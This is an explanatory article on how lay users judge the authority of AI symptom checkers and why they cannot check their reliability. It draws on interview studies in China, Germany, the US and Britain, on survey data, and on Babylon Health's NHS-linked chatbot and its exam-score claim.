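# How people judge the authority of AI symptom checkers, and why they cannot check their reliability

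## What symptom checkers do, and why one user cannot see their error rate

An AI symptom checker is an app, website or chatbot that takes symptoms entered by a lay user and returns possible causes, advice on where to seek care, or both. A lay user is someone without medical training who uses the tool for themselves or someone close to them. There are two rather different kinds of symptom checker.

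The older kind of symptom checker is the question-and-answer app, which a company or hospital builds specifically for checking symptoms. *The Medical Authority of AI* (You, Kou and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sequence in the Chinese apps its interviewees used. The user fills in a profile (age in most apps, and in some also sex, weight, height and medical history), enters the symptoms, and receives a report. Users of Zuoshou Doctor type into a chat window, users of Mighty Doctor pick symptoms from a list, and users of Chunyu Doctor start from a drawing of the human body. Chunyu Doctor's report contains tentative diagnoses, treatment options, suggested doctors and hospitals, and a "similarity ratio", which is the share of people with the same symptoms who turned out to have the disease.

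The newer kind of symptom checker is the general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. It runs on a large language model, a system that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can produce text. The user types whatever seems relevant and reads the reply, so a person without medical knowledge has to decide what is relevant. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects accuracy. The Google team randomly assigned Fitbit health app users to five versions of a chatbot, and 13,917 of them completed at least one conversation. One version left the conversation to the user, as an ordinary chatbot does, while in the other four the software led an interview. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate at placing the right condition among five candidates, judged against diagnoses that some participants had received from a clinician. Breda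 and colleagues add that all the major consumer chatbots still leave the conversation to the user.

Both kinds of tool can return a list of possible causes and triage advice, which covers how urgently to seek care and where. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, used three levels of urgency: emergency (call an ambulance or go to the emergency room), non-emergency (see a doctor, for example within the next week), and self-care (wait and reassess in a few days). The triage advice can be right even when the listed causes are wrong. For example, if the list names a heart attack but the patient has a torn aorta, the advice to call an ambulance is still right. Triage advice can also understate or overstate the urgency. Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024), in *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary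 Emergency Care Center*, describe undertriage, which can leave a sick person at home, as potentially hazardous, and overtriage, which can send a healthy person to hospital, as inefficient.

A quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), which reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. In all, 34% use them for at least one of the eight health reasons Pew listed, such as making sense of lab results or getting information at little cost. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that 51% of adults use chatbots for any purpose, so about half of chatbot users have asked about the cause of symptoms. Pew asked whether people ever do this,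 not how often, and did not ask about dedicated apps. For those apps, You and colleagues cite more than 100 million uses in the United States in 2019.

### Reliability, sensitivity and specificity

A tool's reliability is how often its answers are right, over many cases of the kind people use it for. Researchers usually test symptom checkers on vignettes, which are written patient cases with a known correct answer, and the measured accuracy can depend on which vignettes they use. When Kopka and colleagues built their vignettes from posts that patients had written on an internet forum, the apps' triage advice was right 68% of the time on average, compared with 49% for vignettes that clinicians had written for an earlier test.

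A single percentage also doesn't show whether the errors are missed illnesses or false alarms, so testers use two further measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. For triage, the condition is any serious illness. The counts below are illustrative and cover two invented apps, each used 1,000 times, 20 of them for a serious illness.

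| Over 1,000 uses | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases flagged | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Serious cases missed | 2 | 8 |
| Harmless cases cleared | 882 of 980 | 882 of 980 |
| Harmless cases flagged (false alarms) | 98 | 98 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| All answers right | 90.0% | 89.4% |

Overall, the two apps are right almost equally often, but B misses four times as many serious cases. Software that always displayed "stay at home" would be right more often than either app, in 980 cases out of 1,000, but it would miss every serious case.

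### Authority and trust

None of these figures appears on a user's screen, and people decide whether to believe the tool without them. They rely on something closer to medical authority, the standing that leads people to accept what a source says about health and act on it. You et al. distinguish authority from trust, which they define as a belief within a one-to-one relationship. Authority belongs to a whole structure, which includes hospitals, professional training, certification and licensing, and it can produce trust where no relationship exists yet. For example, a patient who dislikes a new doctor may still fill the prescription because the doctor is licensed and works at a hospital.

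You et al. also point out that when a hospital buys a diagnostic system, its doctors can judge the output, but lay people who download a symptom checker must judge its output themselves, without the medical knowledge to do so. With many other products, practice makes up for missing training, but one user cannot see a symptom checker's error rate.

### Why experience teaches a user little

People learn which weather forecast to believe by watching the weather. Watching their symptoms is a much poorer way to judge a symptom checker, partly because most symptoms go away. According to a HealthDay report on a review by the physician Kurt Kroenke, symptoms improve within weeks to months in most patients. Most people who read "probably a virus, rest at home" will therefore get better, and so will most who read "see a doctor today" and ignore it, whether the advice was good or bad.

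Users often never learn their true diagnosis, which would show whether the symptom checker was right. *Non-specific symptoms as clues to changes in emotional well-being* cites a broad study of primary care in which doctors found no cause for 74% of symptoms over three years of follow-up. *Personalized, Web-Based, Guided Self-Help for Patients With Medically Unexplained Symptoms* gives a lower estimate, with roughly a third of symptoms still unexplained after extensive evaluation, and reports that about half of patients with a physical complaint get a diagnosis at the first visit. These figures cover people who saw a doctor, and those who stay at home on an app's advice learn even less.

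The Google study gives some idea of how few users find out whether a symptom checker was right. Breda and colleagues asked participants for a clinician's diagnosis at the end of the session and, if they had not yet seen anyone, again two weeks later. Of the 13,917 people who described symptoms, 1,228 could be matched to a diagnosis, about 9%. Some of the others surely saw a doctor but did not reply, so the figure understates how many found out. A doctor's diagnosis is also an imperfect check. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 to 15% of clinical encounters end in a diagnostic error.

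Serious cases are also rare, and probably rarer among the people who use these tools most. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for some health reason, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. Kopka and colleagues note that chest pain with shortness of breath most likely indicates a heart attack in an 85-year-old but a panic attack in a 20-year-old.

A calculation with the two apps from the table, again illustrative, shows how much rarity matters. Suppose 2 uses in 100 involve something serious. App A misses 10% of these, so a dangerous miss occurs in 0.2% of all uses. App B misses 40%, which makes 0.8%. The chance of getting through five uses without a dangerous miss is 0.998 to the fifth power for A, or about 99%, and 0.992 to the fifth power for B, or about 96%. After five uses, almost all users of either app have never had a dangerous miss, so the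 two apps look alike to them.

If symptom checker A makes a dangerous miss in 0.2% of uses and B in 0.8%, a user can learn little about which one she has from her own experience. If she began with no idea, five uses without a dangerous miss would raise her confidence that it was A from 50% to about 51%. It would take 87 uses for half of B's users to have experienced a miss, which is more than seventeen years at five uses a year. These calculations assume that users discover every miss, so in practice they would learn even less. The difference would be clear to someone who could follow a million users of each checker to a diagnosis. With five uses each, A's users would experience about 10,000 dangerous misses and B's about 40,000.

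Testers get around the rarity of serious cases by including a high proportion of them. *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (2025) tested four apps on 51 vignettes, 14 of them emergencies. If two in every 100 uses involved an emergency, one person would need about 700 uses to encounter that many.

Five uses do teach people something about false alarms, but it may mislead them. At the rate in the table, about 40 of 100 users will have had at least one false alarm after five uses. Suppose B's makers halved its false alarm rate without changing its rate of missed emergencies. Then only 22 of 100 users of B would have had one, and B would seem the better app despite being more dangerous. This worry is realistic because makers of symptom checkers generally accept more false alarms to avoid missing emergencies. *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage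 Mobile App* reports that they favour sensitivity over specificity for this reason, which often leads to overtriage. Users experience this caution mainly as wasted trips to the doctor.

### Credence goods

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term credence good for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. The term extended an older classification of search goods and experience goods, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates with clothes and wine. Clothes are a search good because a buyer can inspect them in the shop, while wine is an experience good because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it.

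Repairs and medical treatment are credence goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain that the customer can see afterwards only whether the problem is still there. If a car runs again, its owner cannot tell whether it needed the new engine or just a small adjustment. The same article cites a Swiss finding that the average person is a third more likely than a physician, or a member of a physician's family, to undergo one of seven major operations. Patients who can judge the advice seem to receive different treatment.

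People can easily mistake a symptom checker for an experience good, a product whose quality can be judged by using it. They use it, get better, and feel that they have tried it out. Kikuchi and colleagues found that among people who use chatbots for health, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and only 5% not too or not at all helpful. These ratings measure how people felt about the answers, so users of A and users of B would probably give much the same scores.

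The economic theory only partly fits symptom checkers, however. It mainly concerns a seller who knows what the customer needs and may profit from hiding it, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside the case of experts who differ in their ability to diagnose. That difference matters most with symptom checkers, and a developer who has not followed users to a diagnosis may not know the miss rate either. One remedy in the theory is to pay a garage only if the car runs. A symptom checker company paid only by users who recovered would still collect from nearly everyone, because nearly all users recover whatever the app advises.

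### What a novice can go by

Using a symptom checker reveals little about its reliability, so users have to judge it by other signs. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises this problem when he wonders whether anyone can distinguish a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its modern form in *Experts* (2001), where he asks how a novice, while remaining a novice, can be justified in believing one expert over a rival. He distinguishes being an expert, which means having many true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions, from being widely believed to be one. Authority follows reputation, which does not guarantee reliability.

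*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) distinguishes two ways of deciding whom to believe. People can assess the issue themselves, which is very unlikely to work because the experts have had the training, or they can assess how reliable the speakers are. Goldman takes the second way and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have: the experts' arguments, agreement by other experts, appraisal by those who know (including credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records. The cases that follow test each kind in turn.

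Arguments are of limited help to a lay person judging expertise, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a lay person cannot tell whether they are true. A lay person can still watch a debate and notice who rebuts the other side's points and who never manages to, which Goldman accepts as a reasonable sign of greater expertise. He gives much less weight to quickness and smoothness, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. A symptom checker seldom faces an opponent, so its user gets a smooth explanation without a debate to watch.

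Goldman uses probabilities to show that agreement between sources adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a source is three times as likely to name a condition when the patient has it as when the patient does not. Its answer then triples the odds that the patient has the condition. If a second source, equally good and fully independent, names the same condition, the odds triple again. If the second source would have repeated the first one's mistakes as readily as its right answers, its agreement leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, whose number is no evidence for what the guru believes. He requires only that the second source was more likely to agree if the first was right than if it was wrong.

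On this account, credentials are another form of agreement. The people who award a degree or licence certify that the holder has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic, so the credential is only as reliable as their judgement. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession had many credentials but doubtful expertise. For an app, the nearest equivalents are a regulator's approval and a hospital's name on the opening screen.

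An outsider can find out about experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who in 1999 compared published studies of new cancer drugs by who had paid for them. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Knowing who paid for a study therefore tells a novice something about its possible bias. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to detect, because the other experts a novice might consult share it too.

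Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can use, and he explains how a novice can check one. A claim that lay people cannot assess today may become plain to them later. Nobody on the street can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Similarly, a novice can watch a treatment and see the system recover, though Goldman specifies that it must recover faster than untreated systems do. A lone user of a symptom checker cannot make that comparison, because she cannot see how her own illness would have gone untreated. Goldman also argues that repeated success is unlikely to be luck when a question has thousands of possible answers, as the choice of a medicine does. Triage advice has only three or four possible answers, and the mildest is right most of the time, so repeated success is weaker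 evidence of skill. A useful track record must therefore come from someone who has followed many users to a diagnosis. The lay user may never see that record, and if she does, she has to take it on trust.

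## Thirty users in China: what made an app seem authoritative

People who cannot see an app's track record still have to decide whether to believe it. You and colleagues interviewed 30 people in China about how they made that decision. The researchers had seen friends and relatives use symptom checkers and doubted that the tools were safe, despite the high accuracy some companies claimed. They advertised on the social networks WeChat and Weibo, and their contacts passed the notice on. Participants had to be over 18 and to have used an app within the past year to look into a possible illness. The interviews took place in Mandarin over WeChat or Zoom and lasted 30 minutes to an hour.

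The participants were between 20 and 55 years old, though 22 were under 30, and 20 were women. They included a factory packer, a shopkeeper, two bank clerks and several engineers. Two had medical training, so they were not strictly lay users. Seven had consulted an app for someone else, usually a parent or a child, and 22 had used more than one app and could compare them.

You and colleagues used thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages of the transcripts and group the labels into themes. They began with more than thirty labels and ended with four themes: backing by established institutions, the source of the data, the manner of the interaction, and comparison with other sources. This method identifies the reasons people give but cannot show how common each one is, and You and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how authoritative people found the apps.

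A user can judge an app at each of three steps. Filling in the profile shows her which personal details the software uses, entering her symptoms gives her an impression of how thorough it is, and she can compare the report with what she already believes.

A cue is anything a user can see and take as a sign of quality. It helps her only if accurate apps have it more often than inaccurate ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of accurate apps and 80% of inaccurate ones carry a hospital's name. If a user thinks an app is equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate, seeing a hospital's name should raise her confidence that it is accurate from 50% to only about 53%.

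Apps in China differed a great deal in accuracy. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Study on safety performance and condition‑suggestion accuracy*, tested eight symptom apps on the Chinese market with 200 primary care vignettes. The weakest app had the right condition among its top three suggestions in 8.5% of cases and the strongest in 61.5%. Urgency advice varied less. Depending on the app, it was safe in 84.8% to 99.5% of the cases where the app gave any. These ranges do not show how accurate the interviewees' favourite apps were, but they show how large the differences between apps were that a good cue would have had to reflect.

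### Backing by hospitals and large companies

A 28-year-old product manager chose Chunyu Doctor and Mighty Doctor after reading about them on news sites. She thought well of them because specialised companies had developed them, and because Mighty Doctor runs inside Alipay, the payment app. She said people "naturally trust a big platform, a big company". A master's student trusted Chunyu Doctor and Zuoshou Doctor because real doctors also give consultations on the same platforms, whereas anyone can post answers that appear on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. A landscape designer had asked strangers about her symptoms on Baidu's question-and-answer site. She thought they exaggerated her illness because nobody had certified them.

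Visible endorsement by an institution or a well-known company is a sensible reason to prefer an app to an open web search, because somebody at least chose what went into the app. It is much less useful for choosing between apps, because the best-known ones all had it. A provincial hospital in Guangdong developed Intelligent Doctor. The Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre, developed Mighty Doctor with a company that sells AI risk-control services, and large technology companies developed WeDoctor and Chunyu Doctor. The popular apps also had store ratings above 4 out of 5. If the eight apps that Zhu and colleagues tested had similar backing and ratings, users could not have identified the 8.5% app from either cue.

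The backing may also be evidence of something other than reliable symptom checking. Alipay's size is good evidence that it can handle payments, and the doctors who consult on a platform do not necessarily check its software's reports. A hospital has staff who could test an app properly before putting its name on it, but users see only the name and cannot tell whether anyone ran a test.

### Where the data come from

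Some users wanted to know what data the apps were trained on. The product manager said an app would gain credibility by disclosing how many hospitals and medical records its data came from. A 26-year-old government secretary doubted the diagnoses because she suspected that the apps had too little data. The apps were new, and she felt hospitals would not give their records to companies.

Data affect accuracy more directly than a logo does, since software that learns from poor records will usually give poor answers. But neither woman could inspect the data. The secretary's doubt rested on a guess about how hospitals behave, and the Mayo Clinic had helped develop one of the three apps she had used, Mighty Doctor. That doesn't prove that hospital records went into the app, but if they did, her doubt was misplaced distrust, meaning less confidence in a tool than its reliability warrants.

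The disclosure that the product manager asked for would not have settled much either, because even a large set of hospital records covers patients who are sicker than people who consult an app at home. Suppose 10 in 100 hospital patients with a certain kind of headache have a serious illness, compared with 1 in 100 people who have the same headache at home. An app that learned only from the hospital would overstate the risk to home users tenfold. Adding records from more hospitals would make the figure look more reliable without correcting it. Chunyu Doctor's "similarity ratio" is also a count of past cases, and it would have the same problem if those cases came from hospitals. To judge the ratio, a user would need to know who was counted, which hardly anyone would think to ask.

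### Menus, questions and tone

Doctors win confidence partly through their manner and dress. Yue You and colleagues call this charismatic authority and argue that apps acquire something like it through their design.

The master's student thought his results were correct because the app listed symptoms he had, such as a dry throat. This is weak evidence. A dry throat is common, and any app that covers colds will include it, whether or not the app is good at telling a cold from other illnesses that cause a dry throat.

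The same student had a better reason for doubting Chunyu Doctor. When he entered snoring, the app showed him a few related symptoms but included no questions about when they had started or how long they had lasted. A doctor would want to know both, and the app could not use this information without collecting it.

Lay users find it harder to recognise a pointless question. A software engineer who asked Zuoshou Doctor about acne on her face complained that it kept prompting her for other symptoms she didn't have. Some of the prompts were plainly repetitive. But acne can be part of a hormonal disorder, and a doctor who suspected one would also ask about other symptoms. Users may be annoyed by a thorough app as well as a badly written one, and mark both down.

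Menus caused similar trouble. The government secretary had a runny nose and eventually found it under nasal congestion, which she did not have. She concluded that the options were incomplete, although her complaint was mainly about how the menu was organised. Another woman, who worked in IT auditing, could choose only from a preset list, so she treated the result as "only for reference". Her caution seems well placed, because a user who cannot enter her real symptoms will get an answer based on the wrong ones.

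The users disagreed about tone. One man preferred human-like dialogue because it made the apps easier to accept, while the product manager said a cute or childish tone would make her distrust a medical app. A bank trainee liked Zuoshou Doctor's conversational style but cared much more about accuracy. You and colleagues conclude that formal, serious language adds to a medical app's authority and that too much personality can erode it. But a developer can rewrite every sentence from cute to formal without changing the part of the software that works out the diagnosis. Tone is therefore easy to fake, though it might still carry a little information if developers who are careless about wording are also careless about medicine.

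Chatbots have since removed many of the things these users complained about. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes older symptom checkers as rigid, and reports on 25 patients who kept diaries of their use of large language models over four weeks. Besides seeking a diagnosis, the patients used the chatbots to weigh decisions, prepare for appointments, understand medical terms and find emotional support. Chatbot users don't have to find "runny nose" in a menu. The woman who wanted to describe symptoms in her own words could now do so, and would probably trust the answer more. Yet in the Google study by Breda and colleagues, the version that let users talk freely did worse. The rigid menus irritated users, but they also showed them that something might be missing.

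### Doctors, other apps and the user's own body

Participants also compared the apps with hospitals. The bank trainee did not trust the apps with severe diseases because even a famous doctor needs blood tests and scans. The government secretary said doctors have tacit knowledge from seeing many patients. A software engineer said a hospital keeps records and takes responsibility when something goes wrong, but he did not know who would be responsible for an app's mistake. These are good reasons to see a doctor about anything serious, but they apply to nearly every app, so they do not help people choose between apps.

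A doctoral student noticed that the apps told users to go to hospital or call an ambulance if they felt particularly unwell, and he took this as caution about their own diagnoses. Such warnings are also a poor way to tell reliable apps from unreliable ones, because any developer worried about being sued will add them.

Many people cross-checked one tool's answer against another source. A project manager said she would never rely on one app, but might believe a result if Baidu gave the same one. The doctoral student entered similar symptoms into three apps and considered them qualified if the diagnoses were similar. The bank trainee consulted online doctors and then AI tools, and compared this to a controlled experiment. Agreement is weaker evidence when the sources make the same mistakes. The factory packer had a riskier rule, and went to hospital if all three of her apps suggested it. If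 she went only then, one app that missed an emergency would keep her at home.

#### A match with a doctor's diagnosis

A 30-year-old freelancer tried Zuoshou Doctor after a doctor had given a diagnosis. The app gave the same result, and she decided it was reliable. Of the cues in the study, this comes closest to a real test, because she could compare the app's answer with the doctor's.

Of the eight apps in Zhu and colleagues' study, the best was about seven times as likely as the worst to have the right condition in its top three. Suppose a user has one of these two apps and thinks each is equally likely. One such match should raise her confidence that she has the best one from 50% to about 88%. She can therefore learn much more about an app's skill at naming illnesses from one confirmed diagnosis than she can about missed emergencies from many uneventful uses.

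In practice, she learns less from one match. If the two apps were right 60% and 40% of the time, it would raise her confidence only to 60%. Her illness was also probably common, and even a poor app may get a common illness right. Someone who knows the diagnosis may also describe the symptoms in a way that leads to it. And a match on the name of an illness doesn't show how an app would handle chest pain.

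#### The pharmacist

The app Zuoshou Doctor recommended a medicine for joint pain to a 24-year-old doctoral student. It seemed to fit his symptoms, so he went to a pharmacy to buy it. The pharmacist had only a similar medicine and told him that it would not cure arthritis. The student began to doubt the app, which had not made him feel he needed to see a doctor, and planned to see one.

This was a better check than another app would have been. The pharmacist had training, was talking about a particular patient's problem, and was arguing against a sale. Pharmacists presumably object more often to bad recommendations than to good ones, which makes their objections a useful cue. However, the comment was about a similar medicine, and a drug that cannot cure arthritis may still relieve the pain, so it was weaker evidence about the app than the student thought. It did send him to someone who could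 examine the patient.

After he twisted his leg playing badminton, the student also consulted an app, Chunyu Doctor, for other possibilities because he thought the school doctor's diagnosis was inaccurate. You and colleagues describe authority as spread across a network in which doctors usually rank highest, though a user may also turn from a doctor to an app.

#### How the user feels

The quickest way for users to check an app was to compare its answer with what they knew or believed about their own bodies. A 50-year-old woman who was going through menopause and sleeping badly praised an app's skill at diagnosis after it listed menopausal problems as a possible cause, though her age and sleeplessness would suggest menopause to almost anyone. An undergraduate who had tried several apps after playing basketball trusted Zuoshou Doctor because it alone named low blood sugar, which he already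 believed was usual after a game. Low blood sugar is only one possible reason for feeling unwell after sport, and the other apps may have been closer. A user who judges apps by whether they match his own opinion can't learn from them that the opinion is wrong.

In the opposite case, a 27-year-old software engineer received a report that gave him a 90% chance of brain atrophy, the shrinking of brain tissue. He dismissed it because he did not think he was that unhealthy. He was very probably right, since the condition is rare at his age and no questionnaire could justify 90% without a scan. But his reasoning was poor, because it would also have led him to reject a correct warning about any of the many serious illnesses, including many early cancers, that do not make people feel seriously ill.

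A 52-year-old bank clerk used her bodily sensations more safely. She would go to hospital if her symptoms felt serious, whatever the app advised. Feeling very ill is a good reason to seek care even when an app suggests waiting, but feeling fine is a much weaker reason to ignore an app that advises going to hospital.

### Why users look beyond the app

According to You et al., users do this partly because they lack the medical knowledge that clinicians use to assess a diagnostic tool. Users rely instead on a wider network of companies, hospitals, search engines, other apps and acquaintances.

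The explanation fits most of the interviews, but that does not make the network reliable. Its members' opinions are useful only if they know something about medicine or the app's record. The pharmacist did, but Alipay's size and the user's own hunch provided no such knowledge. One man used Chunyu Doctor because he lived far from a hospital, and the software engineer with the supposed brain atrophy mentioned specialist fees of 300 yuan, which he said most families could hardly afford. So people often open the app to avoid seeing a doctor, which would be the most useful check on its advice.

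Based on their findings, You and colleagues offer advice for designers. Apps should disclose their developers, sponsors and data sources. They might display relevant results from Baidu, or doctors' diagnoses of similar cases, so users can compare. They should accept symptoms more flexibly, improve their follow-up questions, and imitate established diagnostic procedures to gain authority. They should also warn users of the risks and let them reach a doctor-like service when in doubt.

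Better questions and access to a doctor would probably make the advice safer. Several of the other suggestions would mainly make an app more convincing, and a poor app could adopt them as easily as a good one. Showing Baidu results inside the app would be a weaker check than users' own searches, because the developer would choose which results appear. The list omits the app's accuracy, which would help users more than any of these disclosures if someone independent measured it.

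### Users in Germany, the United States and Britain

The 30 participants cannot represent all users. They came from one country, most were young, and some were recruited through the researchers' acquaintances. All had chosen to use the apps, and they were recalling events up to a year old. The interviews also predate today's chatbots. The biggest gap is that You and colleagues never tested whether the apps had been right, so nobody can tell which of the 30 were right to trust them. Tests from the same period suggest that some were not. The review *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (2022) found that older symptom checkers put the correct diagnosis first in only 19% to 38% of cases.

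Koch, Steffen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Laypersons’ Experiences With a Mobile Symptom Checker App*, analysed interviews from early 2022 with 15 German users of one app, Ada. Most were well educated and in their twenties. Like the users in China, they preferred the app to a search engine, which one user found more worrying and less trustworthy, and compared its results with what they already believed. Ada suggested that one user had a torn ligament or a fracture and advised a visit to the emergency room. This user had had a similar injury before, found a fracture implausible and decided to wait two or three days. Another, who worked for a health insurer, thought it exaggerated to send people with tonsillitis to crowded emergency rooms. Koch and colleagues found that users sometimes dismissed advice as unrealistic when it did not fit their own idea of the problem, and that this kept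 them from seeing a doctor.

Some scepticism about Ada's diagnoses was reasonable. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Based Chatbots in Analyzing Orthopedic Pathologies* (2025) reports a test on 30 orthopaedic vignettes in which Ada's diagnosis was correct in 54.2% of cases, compared with 84.4% for doctors and 26.7% for each of two other apps. But the user with the injured ligament rejected both the diagnosis and the triage advice. Someone who may have a fracture or a torn ligament has reason to get examined, even if the app cannot tell which it is.

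The two groups differed over telling doctors about an app's results. One of the Chinese participants, a medical student, said she would share them as a useful reference. The German users mostly did not mention them, because they expected doctors to react badly to anything resembling "Dr. Google". They could still privately compare the doctor's diagnosis with Ada's, but they gave up the chance to hear the doctor explain any difference.

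Peng, Kanthawala and colleagues (2016), in *A qualitative study of user perceptions of mobile health apps*, spoke to 44 smartphone owners in the United States in 2014 about fitness, diet and similar apps. None had used a medical app. They trusted friends' recommendations most, and also went by ratings, familiar brands, their doctors' opinions and their own trials. Trying out a fitness app works quite well as a test. One woman compared the calories on her app with those on a treadmill, and felt she could tell over time if the app was "lying". A symptom checker's user has no similar reading to compare with the app's result, and a friend's recommendation is worth less because the friend couldn't check the result either.

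*Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom* (El-Osta, Riboli-Sasco and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these influences in a British survey of 634 adults in early 2024. It compared users with non-users, adjusting for age, sex, education and other characteristics. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that people who agreed with a statement were more likely to have used a symptom checker. If the confidence interval includes 1, the survey does not establish a link.

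| Statement | Adjusted odds ratio for use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom checkers are easy to use | 8.17 | 4.25 to 15.71 |
| Using one is reassuring | 3.85 | 2.28 to 6.50 |
| I trust their triage advice | 2.33 | 1.33 to 4.06 |
| I trust their diagnoses | 2.24 | 1.32 to 3.79 |
| My family and friends would encourage me to use one | 2.05 | 1.24 to 3.41 |
| My GP would encourage me to use one | 1.34 | 0.79 to 2.24 |

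With an odds ratio of 2.05, if 80% of people without encouraging friends had used a symptom checker, about 89% of those with encouraging friends would have, not twice as many. The statements also concern what respondents thought their friends or GP would do, not actual encouragement. Because the survey took place at a single time, the influence could run the other way. People who already use symptom checkers may assume that their friends approve, and may find the tools easy because they have practised.

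The survey does not show whether friends matter more than doctors, because the two confidence intervals overlap widely. It also used a convenience sample, drawn mostly from an online panel, and 86% of respondents had used a symptom checker. Three-quarters agreed that the tools were not yet safe enough to rely on alone. Yet of those who had received advice on what to do, 28% said they always followed it and 60% said they did so most of the time. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the tools had advised about 80% of these people to consult a health professional.

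Nearly four in five respondents had used NHS 111, the National Health Service's own online and telephone triage service. This may explain the weak result for GPs, since a GP's approval may have added little to a tool that already carried the health service's name.

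## Babylon in Britain: a health service's backing and a company's accuracy claims

Babylon Health, a London company that Ali Parsa founded in 2013, could link its symptom checker to the well-known name of the National Health Service (NHS). In November 2017 Babylon and a GP surgery in Hammersmith, west London, launched GP at Hand, which gave NHS patients free video appointments through Babylon's app. The app also included the symptom checker, a chatbot. Iacobucci (2018), in *Smartphone GP consultation app cost CCG £150 000 in first two months*, reports that the surgery's patient list grew from 4,970 to 16,117 within two months.

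Babylon's billboards in London promised an NHS doctor "in minutes – for free", and the health secretary, Matt Hancock, called the company "revolutionary", according to LSE's *Can the NHS crisis be solved by partnering with tech start-ups?* (2026). *Could an app replace your GP?* (Forsdick, 2018) reported that he also used the app. In October 2018 the Advertising Standards Authority banned the adverts as misleading, because patients had to leave their own surgery first and could wait weeks to re-register. The ruling concerned waiting times, so it gave patients no reason to doubt the chatbot.

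The NHS and its regulators had checked a good deal, but mostly things other than the accuracy of the chatbot's advice. Someone who saw the NHS's backing and Babylon's accuracy claims might well conclude that the NHS had tested the chatbot and found its advice accurate.

### What the health service checked

NHS England's *GP at Hand*, a fact sheet, describes an ordinary GP practice with the same type of contract as other surgeries. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects healthcare providers in England, regulated the practice, and the General Medical Council regulated its doctors. NHS England says that a group including its own GPs and an independent GP met members of the practice in August 2017 and reviewed the clinical model, governance and patient safety. The fact sheet does not mention any test of the chatbot's answers.

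The CQC inspected the practice in January 2019 and rated it "Good" overall. The CQC's *GP at hand* (2019) covers matters such as immunisation rates, cancer screening, referrals and record keeping. It also states that the symptom checker "does not triage patients" and is an optional source of health information. Patients therefore could not learn from the rating how well the chatbot judged urgency. Yet Babylon's own scientists called the software they were developing the Babylon Triage and Diagnostic System, and compared it with doctors at both triage and diagnosis.

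The chatbot's status as a medical device meant even less, because it was a class I device, the lowest-risk category. According to MedCity News (2021), makers of such devices in Britain had to register them with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) but did not have to go through an approval process.

One check came closer to assessing accuracy. The law firm Capsticks reported in November 2018 that NHS England considered all the technology in GP at Hand to meet NHS safety standards (*Babylon GP at Hand safety restrictions lifted following NHS England review*, 2018). Babylon later told the BMJ that NHS reviewers had praised its validation as "a robust assessment methodology" (*Row over Babylon’s chatbot shows lack of regulation*, 2020). This is evidence in the company's favour, since the reviewers presumably saw more than the public did. But they were praising how Babylon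 tested its software, and its statement to the BMJ didn't include the results, which someone deciding whether to trust the app would want to know.

The CQC could find fault with services within its remit. In July 2017 it inspected Babylon's separate private video service and raised concerns that patients could misuse prescriptions and that their regular GPs did not always receive information. Babylon went to the High Court to stop the report, lost, and agreed to pay £11,000 of the regulator's costs (Digital Health News, *Babylon Healthcare drops legal challenge against CQC*, 2017). Babylon said that the report contained inaccuracies and that the company had a "duty" to point out the CQC's shortcomings (Digital Health News, *Babylon Health Services says it has 'duty' to point out CQC 'shortcomings'*, 2017). CQC (2019) confirmed that Babylon had fixed the problems by February 2019.

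### The exam claim

On 27 June 2018, at an event streamed live from the Royal College of Physicians, Babylon announced that its AI could diagnose common illnesses as well as doctors. It reported a score of 81% on questions from the exam that GPs take at the end of their training, against an average pass mark of 72%. Parsa said the machine had passed "with flying colours in its first go", according to Digital Health News' *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’* (2018). Some newspapers went further, including the South China Morning Post, which reported a claim that the chatbot had scored higher than real doctors.

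The evidence was in a paper the company published at the same time, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018). Razzaki, Baker and colleagues ran the software on cases taken from practice material, 15 based on the written part of the exam and 36 based on the part with simulated patients. The right condition was among the software's top three suggestions in 13 of the 15 (86.7%) and 27 of the 36 (75.0%). The published 81% seems to be the midpoint of these two percentages. Counting all 51 cases equally gives 40 right, or 78%.

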